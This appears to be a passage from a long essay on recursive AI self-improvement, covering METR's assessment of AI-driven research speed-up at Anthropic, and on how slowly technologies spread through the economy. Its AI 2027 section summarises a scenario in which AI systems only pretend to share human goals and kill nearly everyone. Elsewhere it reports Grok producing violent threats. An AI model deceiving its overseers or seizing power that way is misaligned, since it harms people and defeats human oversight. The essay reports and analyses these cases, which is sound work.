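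These results show that skilled humans are not close to the ceiling for persuasion in general, at least in typed conversation. (Canvassers normally talk to people in person, so the format put them at a disadvantage.) The results do not yet settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim about persuading people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing an opinion. Giving to charity costs money, which on a strict reading is against one's interest, but most donors would say they wanted to give. Testing the claim requires a case in which people end up plainly worse off and would regret what they did, such as handing over a password or signing a bad loan. Few ethics committees would approve that experiment, so the first good evidence may come from fraud cases.

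## Whether AI can speed up its own development

A machine that matched people at every kind of thinking would also match them at AI research, and could help build its successor. Each new system might then speed up work on the next, and decades of progress might take only a few years. Progress might instead slow down, because each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

### Good's argument

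The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, described the loop in which AI speeds up its own development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
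3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

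The fourth step of Good's argument needs more support, because each machine could improve on the last without causing an explosion. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and the improvements that follow are 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion needs improvements that stay large and keep coming quickly, and Good didn't show that they would.

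An AI that outperforms any single researcher might not outperform the whole field. Thousands of people work on AI, and a machine slightly better than the best of them would add only one researcher. Its owner could run thousands of copies, but each copy needs computing power, so AI's ability to speed up its own development depends on the supply of chips as well as on how capable it is.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the shape of the curve

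Vernor Vinge gave dates for an intelligence explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single computer, a large network, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

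Vinge also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further improvement needed. Hardware kept improving, but this only weakly supports Vinge, since engineers with good design software can improve chips for decades without any machine taking over the job.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew on a longer historical record. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next. His favourite evidence was the computing power that $1,000 buys, which rose steeply through the twentieth century as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

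Kurzweil accepted Modis's point that any single technology follows an S-curve. Vacuum tubes leveled off, for example, but by then transistors were taking over. Kurzweil argued that the chain of successors has no foreseeable limit. Modis thought the chain as a whole could follow an S-curve too. He also thought the historical milestones Kurzweil had used, some of them from Modis's own list, could fit an S-curve that is steepest about now.

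More data of the same kind can't do much to settle whether growth is near a ceiling, because when a technology on a standard S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is only a tenth lower than at the start. Answering the question requires knowing what drives the growth.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, argued for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, about whether AI could speed up its own development. Yudkowsky thought one project might cross a threshold and go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or less. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

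Hanson thought economic growth could become much faster. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. Another such jump would cut the doubling time to weeks. But he expected much of the world economy to share in it, because firms trade with one another, copy each other and hire each other's staff. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, and his laboratory never outpaced the rest of the world.

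Hanson considered this record of past innovations, along with theories that economists had tested against it, the decisive evidence. Yudkowsky thought the record was nearly irrelevant. Engelbart's tools had improved but the brains using them had not, he argued, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would get better at making further improvements. He looked for evidence in cases where small changes had huge effects. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and share most of their design, yet only humans built cities. He also pointed to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction doubled every couple of minutes because each generation of splitting atoms released 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before, and it would have died out if that figure had been 0.9994.

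Events since then have supported each man on different points. Several companies now release models of similar ability within months of each other, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project pulling far ahead. But Hanson also expected machine ability to come from a huge number of specialised pieces, and the leading systems get most of theirs from one general training method. He could answer that the training data itself consists of a huge number of specialised pieces. In 2008, neither man could say which side of the threshold AI research would fall on.

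### When the loop speeds up and when it dies down

Economists write the threshold as an equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the effort that goes into research. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast the easy ideas run out. At β = 1, twice as good a program grows half as fast for the same effort.

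If AI does the research and R rises in step with A, the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Only the size of λ relative to β matters, so β can be set to 1.

Each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if λ is 0.7. This assumes that everything research needs grows along with the software. But research also uses computing power to test ideas, and better software doesn't make more chips. Suppose computing has a 45% share in research effort and the amount available stays fixed. The software then drives only the other 55%, so a λ of 1.2 falls to 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

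| Case, with β = 1 | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2, computing keeps pace | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| λ = 0.7, computing keeps pace | 1.23 | 30 years |
| λ = 1.2, computing fixed | 1.27 | 36 years |

With computing fixed, the loop could accelerate only if λ exceeded 1.82. The top row can't describe the whole process either, because if the doublings kept getting shorter forever, software would become infinitely good after 7.7 years. Some limit must therefore stop the process, and the practical dispute is over how much software improves before then.

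*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) supplied the best-known evidence on β. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Falling research productivity, which sceptics often cite as proof that self-improvement must peter out, shows only that β is above zero. Chips improved roughly a millionfold at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, that puts β at about 0.2, because a million to the power 0.2 is about 16. If chips had been able to do their own research, and research had needed nothing else, the loop would have accelerated strongly. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which would end the loop quickly.

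Nobody knows which of these is more like AI software. The research group Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress depend on thin data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result almost tenfold. It adds that much of the progress may come from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, computing power matters even more than a 45% share implies.

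### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at AI speeding up its own research and development (R&D) inside a working company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with the company's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how they examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power used for training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

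The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends a good deal on the method. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models brings it down to 1.4. METR's staff disagreed, but most of those on the project settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

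The unreleased models affect the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) observes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. That is hard to argue when the unreleased models are included.

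METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, so it may exaggerate improvement at real work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could increase the pace further.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and much less from work that AI did on its own, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the findings the same way. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

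Anthropic thinks AI can speed up its own development without good research judgment. According to The Decoder, the company concedes that today's methods may never give AI such judgment, but argues that most progress between big breakthroughs is routine work, and that automating this work already produces compounding gains. But if people must still do 5% of the work and do it no faster than before, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however good the AI becomes. That would still be an enormous speed-up, but it can keep compounding only if the human share keeps shrinking.

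The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but defended the decision. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

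### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), which looks at the computing used for research as well as for final training runs. The difference is large because, as Denain and Wu explain in a study for Epoch AI, the final run comes after a long exploration, in which companies use computing for trial runs, for generating training data and for models they never release. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research computing,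 AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. The 45% share comes from this formula. If AI doubles the staff's effective labour and the company doubles its research computing to match, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by 46%, so AI by itself accounts for less than half the gain.

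His case depends partly on what Anthropic had reason to do, and figures on how fast its research computing grew would considerably strengthen or weaken it. But the point matters for the loop even if AI's usefulness prompted the purchase, because Anthropic can copy software at almost no cost, while somebody has to manufacture and power every additional chip.

By the same formula, if computing had stayed fixed, researchers would have had to become about 3.2 times as productive to cause the whole 1.9-fold speed-up. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own gain at around twelvefold, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A gain that large would have made progress nearly four times as fast, about double what METR measured. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

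Counting code gives a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that help from Mythos was worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast. If he was right, and later models haven't been much more helpful, something besides faster staff must have contributed to the 1.9.

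Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup by a factor of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

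The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy uses a doubling as its test. Progress must run at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. In May 2026, METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much.

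Even a confirmed doubling would leave the question about λ and β open. In the bottom row of the table, λ is 1.2 and computing is fixed. If AI suddenly triples the research labour in that case, progress roughly doubles, which matches METR's finding. Easy ideas then start to run out, and after three more doublings of software quality, progress returns to its original pace. Both sides should therefore expect one jump in speed when AI first becomes useful in research, but they disagree about whether more jumps will follow.

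*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the links in the loop in much the same way. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Tom Davidson, who has long studied such feedback loops, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, so he expects full automation of AI research sooner. The second link depends on whether a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. A doubling without such a bottleneck is evidence against economists who expected the bottleneck immediately, but it could still appear later. Davidson raised his estimate of a runaway explosion only moderately. That seems about right on this evidence, which means that an AI that can do all of AI research may arrive soon and still not set off an explosion.

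### AI 2027 and its record

The *AI 2027* scenario describes in detail what happens if the loop does run away. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models to do AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster with the models' help than they would with human researchers alone. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and China steals the model soon afterwards. In March OpenBrain has a model that codes better than any person, and by September a still better one produces a year's worth of progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

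The story then splits into two endings. In one, the two countries race on, and AI systems that have only pretended to share human goals kill nearly everyone by about 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds systems its staff can monitor, and a small group of people ends up controlling them. AI 2027 presents its title year as a plausible date, though some of its authors expected these events to come years later.

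In early 2026, they graded the scenario's first year themselves and estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the less exact predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027. The same adjustment puts superintelligence in 2029. For a household, a delay from 2027 to 2029 matters much less than one from 2029 to 2060.

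After METR's assessment, Zvi judged that reality was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but that depends on which measures are compared. *AI 2027* has AI doubling the pace of algorithmic progress around late 2026, whereas METR measured overall progress, which also depends on growth in the computing power used for training. If algorithms normally account for half of overall progress, and the overall pace doubles while computing growth holds steady, then algorithms are improving three times as fast, which the scenario did not expect before January 2027. However, Naam's estimates from company data put AI's performance at real work far behind the scenario. AI's speed-up of its own development may be roughly on schedule for tasks that a computer can grade and late for other tasks.

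Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows a similar split in accuracy. He published it in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, and correctly predicted a wave of excitement about chatbots, very large models that handle images as well as text, and companies building assistants on top of those models. He concedes that his social predictions were weaker. One was that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate territories, each with its own version of the truth.

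One forecaster's record is a small sample, but *AI 2027* will be right only if its technical and political predictions both come true. It describes AI speeding up its own development inside one company, and how governments, spies and the public respond.

### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of METR's findings without giving up their view, because they distinguish between what a system can do and how much power it has to change the world. Self-improvement makes a system more capable, but its power also depends on permission, money, materials and knowledge of how things turn out in practice, all of which come from outside the software.

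Some of that knowledge takes time to collect, however clever the collector is. A plant breeder with a perfect design for a new wheat still has to wait for it to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example. Developers learned what the cars got wrong by putting them on roads, but they could put only a few there until the cars were safe, so they learned slowly. The same applies to any work where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI can't learn how to run a hospital from its own code, and no hospital will let it practise freely on patients. So AI research may speed up a great deal while firms and professions adopt AI slowly.

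The supply of computing also limits the feedback loop itself. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories still use only part of the world's AI computing, which has let them expand faster than total production. Within a few years they may use so much of it that they can grow only as fast as chip factories and power plants do. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that making it grow faster would take dramatic economic changes. Rising revenue might bring about those changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue buys more computing, so this is also a feedback loop, but one that depends on customers and construction.

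The reply is much more convincing about hospitals than about AI companies. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Some outside limits are also human decisions. A permit that takes three years because an office is slow could take three weeks if people wanted it badly enough, as the AI Futures Project argues about superintelligence and red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to a long record of technologies that ran into such limits, but they have no general proof that the limits will hold.

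If progress kept accelerating at a company whose computing power for research had stopped growing, that would count against their reply, because it would show that software can sustain the feedback loop without more chips. Equally fast gains on work that no computer can grade would also count against it, as would a laboratory where AI chose the research directions and people no longer made any difference to the results. Companies could produce evidence of all three by the end of 2027, if they let outsiders see it.

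The strongest evidence against the view that slow steps limit how much AI can speed up progress would be a sharp fall in the time those steps take, such as testing a medicine or building a chip factory. That evidence would also take the longest to appear.

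## How long new abilities take to spread through the economy

AI could make AI research much faster without changing much in the average office. Somebody has to turn each new ability into a product, firms have to buy it, and people have to rearrange their work around it. The ordinary-technology view rests largely on how long these steps took with earlier technologies.

### Computers and dynamos

By the 1980s American companies had been buying computers for thirty years, and economists could not find the benefit. The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to a review in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. There, Solow (1987) noted that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution.

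Output per hour worked in the United States grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Output per hour doubles in 21 years at the earlier rate and in 58 years at the later one.

Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity. One is that computers were still a small part of the economy's equipment. If a kind of equipment makes up 2% of what a firm puts into production, having 20% more of it raises output by only about 0.4%. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than forty years after companies got their first computers, and stayed higher for about a decade.

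In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) remarked that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

### Forty years in the factory

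Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows the change through the reports of engineers and factory owners who lived through it.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts and pulleys carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

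Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts, belts and pulleys where they were. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now take its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered one group of machines. A department could work late without turning every shaft in the building, and the machines could face any direction. In 1897 a wheel manufacturer in Connecticut built a factory with six wings, which would have been very awkward to power by belt. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of those costs.

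The larger gain came from unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building, put skylights in lighter roofs and add new departments without stopping production. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported that manufacturers had told him output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Yet unit drive did not become common until the 1920s.

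| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, but output per hour grew only about 1.1% a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew about 5.6% a year. The timing fits the idea that the gains came from redesigning factories and not from the motors alone, but doesn't prove it, because moving assembly lines also spread in those years.

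David blamed much of the delay on sunk costs. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. Devine adds that unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, that toolmakers had to redesign machines built for belts, and that many small firms had no electricity until the power companies reached them. Owners also needed expert help, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation work for free. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

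In an earlier version of his argument, David (1989) warned that the parallel between computers and dynamos has many limitations if people take it very literally.

### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI, and Narayanan's World Bank slides list what slows AI down at each of their four stages.

- Methods: researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading AI systems.
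- Products: a model that usually works is not yet a product that customers can rely on, and closing the gap can take longer than building the model.
- Early adoption: people need time to learn what a tool is good for, and where mistakes are dangerous they have to test it first.
- Adaptation: organisations have to change how they work, and governments may have to change laws.

The limits also affect one another. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so the products improve more slowly when adoption is slow.

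As evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor point to about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of the organisations still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One tool for spotting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

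### From cheaper drafting to cheaper law

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that law is a hard case for rapid change, although it looks like an easy one because lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing. AI lowers the price of outputs, such as a brief or a contract, but clients pay for outcomes, such as a settled dispute. Several things have to change before cheaper outputs lead to cheaper outcomes.

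People need legal permission to use AI tools in some fields. More than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but it lists legal doctrines that few people have heard of. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help, and asked a court to protect them from the state's ban on practising law without a licence. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court removed the protection, ruling that he had applied the wrong test. An AI system could explain the form for almost nothing, but whoever offered it would face the same legal uncertainty.

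Rules on who may own a law firm also keep prices up, because they shut out large companies that could handle billing and marketing for many lawyers. In a 2017 survey, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administration and chasing payment. Curl and colleagues accept that AI could lower fees by taking over some of this work, even if lawyers still wrote every brief.

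Both sides in a lawsuit can use AI. In a dispute that costs each side $50,000, drafting and reviewing documents might account for $30,000. If AI halves the cost per page, each side's bill falls to $35,000. But if both sides then produce twice as many pages to keep up with each other, their bills return to $50,000 and the judge has twice as much to read.

Something like this may have happened when documents went digital. American lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Software made documents easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could demand too many or hand over more than the other side could easily review. Among the 200 largest American companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Contracts also grew longer, with merger agreements going from 35 pages in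 1996 to 88 in 2016.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Prices rose by about a quarter between 2000 and 2008, which leaves a real increase of around 40%. Companies may also have fought more cases, and longer contracts may be better ones. Curl and colleagues admit that the data are too limited to show what digitisation caused.

The last limit is how much time judges and clients have. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all public money for civil legal aid into the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30% at most. AI could help judges work faster, but Curl and colleagues want people to keep deciding cases, which they say is a value judgment rather than a prediction.

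States can remove some of these obstacles. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses licensed under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah, where the same technology was available, allowed similar experiments and received only twenty complaints. But lawyers' groups objected, the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements, and the number of businesses fell from 39 to 11.

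The argument applies best to disputes between two sides. A will or a simple letter has no opponent, and Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant to rule out AI making some legal services cheaper. They describe a man who had a chatbot prepare a document and then paid a lawyer only to check it, for a fraction of the usual fee.

### How firms and programmers use AI

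The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about a tenth of firms said yes. It then widened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to more than a sixth. Because the new wording caused the jump, a chart that joins the two series greatly exaggerates the speed of adoption. The survey also counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with 30,000, so it is a poor measure of how many people work with AI.

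In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, far more respondents say their companies use AI than report any effect on their companies' earnings. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

Software offers the most detailed evidence, because programmers leave a record of each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when developers in the comparison group were less likely to be using AI without the researchers knowing. They also checked that the two groups had been following the same trend before adoption.

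| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, the bundles of changes that developers record | 2.8 |
| Pull requests, which ask colleagues to accept finished work | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The three kinds of tool were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch.

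They measure the bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. For a single stage at which code (X) and human effort (H) count equally, it gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% from its starting level. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling as long as human effort stays the same.

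The researchers then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them; the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could help most. Software is also AI's most advanced market, so results in other industries may differ.

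Evidence from earlier tools suggests that the gains are smaller and that some people do not benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on a study that estimated AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

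### The case for fast diffusion

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. To get the full benefit of electric motors, a factory owner had to buy them, find a supply of power and rebuild the factory, whereas someone with a phone or a laptop can start using ChatGPT in a minute, often for free.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes this case in the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks they looked for AI in the wrong places. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, computer specialists and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask a chatbot. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and he says this matches what he sees among his colleagues. In other surveys he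 cites, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, 62% of programmers used it to help with coding, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week.

Alexander's explanation is that AI is enough like a person to fit into existing jobs. Lawyers already know how to use a paralegal's help, so they can use a chatbot without reorganising their firm. Few people could have installed one of the older prediction tools by themselves, but millions now use language models on their own initiative, often against company policy.

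He also doubts that caution will slow everyone down. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and produce violent threats for hours. The company took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

This is good evidence that individuals adopt AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that their work has changed, because a doctor who has asked ChatGPT one question counts the same in such a survey as one who consults it about every patient. If four-fifths of lawyers took up AI within a year, as Alexander's source found, early adoption in law was very fast, but those lawyers still faced the obstacles to lowering clients' prices that Curl and colleagues describe.

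### Why the measures disagree

If 40 of a company's 100 employees use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, 40% of the staff are users, but they use it for only 40 of the company's 4,000 working hours, or 1%. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, output rises by 0.25%. A report that 40% of the staff use AI and a report that AI has barely raised output can therefore both be right.

American figures for August 2024 are similar. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is a quarter of the share of hours, as in the imaginary company.

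The number of AI users grows fastest at the start and then has to level off as fewer people are left to adopt it. The hours each user spends with it can keep rising long afterwards. If 40 employees go from using AI one hour a week to ten, the number of users stays the same while the gain in output rises tenfold. User numbers therefore make AI seem to spread faster than it does in the early years, and may later make it look as if it has stopped spreading.

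Alexander objects that hours of use can understate AI's effect. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has changed how they shop. A government official might get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Agents that work overnight add no human hours. He suggests that what people will pay is a better guide to how much AI matters to them, and by that measure AI is growing very fast.

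Revenue is an imperfect measure too, because customers pay before they know whether a purchase will be worth it. A bank that spends $10 million on an AI trial adds $10 million to its suppliers' sales even if it abandons the trial a year later. Similarly, the companies that sold electric motors in the 1890s did good business decades before their customers' productivity jumped. Revenue also leaves out most of the benefit to people who use free versions.

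Productivity comes closest to what most people mean by economic change, and it responds last. A firm that is reorganising pays for training, new software and mistakes immediately but benefits later, so its productivity can fall before it rises. Official statistics also miss gains that nobody pays for, such as a clear answer to a medical question. Both camps should therefore expect slow productivity growth in 2026. Slow growth would become a serious problem for the transformative view only if it continued for several years while spending and hours of use kept rising.

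### Can AI do the adapting itself?

AI can help firms adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. It can write the program that connects it to a firm's old accounting system, produce a training course for the staff and suggest a new way to organise the office. If lack of expertise is what usually holds firms back, AI should spread much faster than electricity did, because it could give every firm the kind of help that Detroit Edison's free engineers provided.

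The history of factories suggests that a lack of expertise is only one reason new technology spreads slowly. Crocker had published the gains from unit drive by 1901, and by 1904 most engineers expected it to replace the other systems for nearly all large machine tools, but it took about another twenty years to become common. Owners were waiting for old equipment to wear out, for toolmakers to redesign their machines and for power companies to reach them. Better advice would have helped with the redesign, but much less with worn equipment or access to power.

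A firm can adopt a chatbot without scrapping a building, so David's main explanation for the delay applies less to office work. It still applies to factories, and Alexander agrees that the barriers are higher where firms need robots or have to refit their plants. Office firms are reluctant to write off other things, such as contracts, old software and the skills of senior staff.

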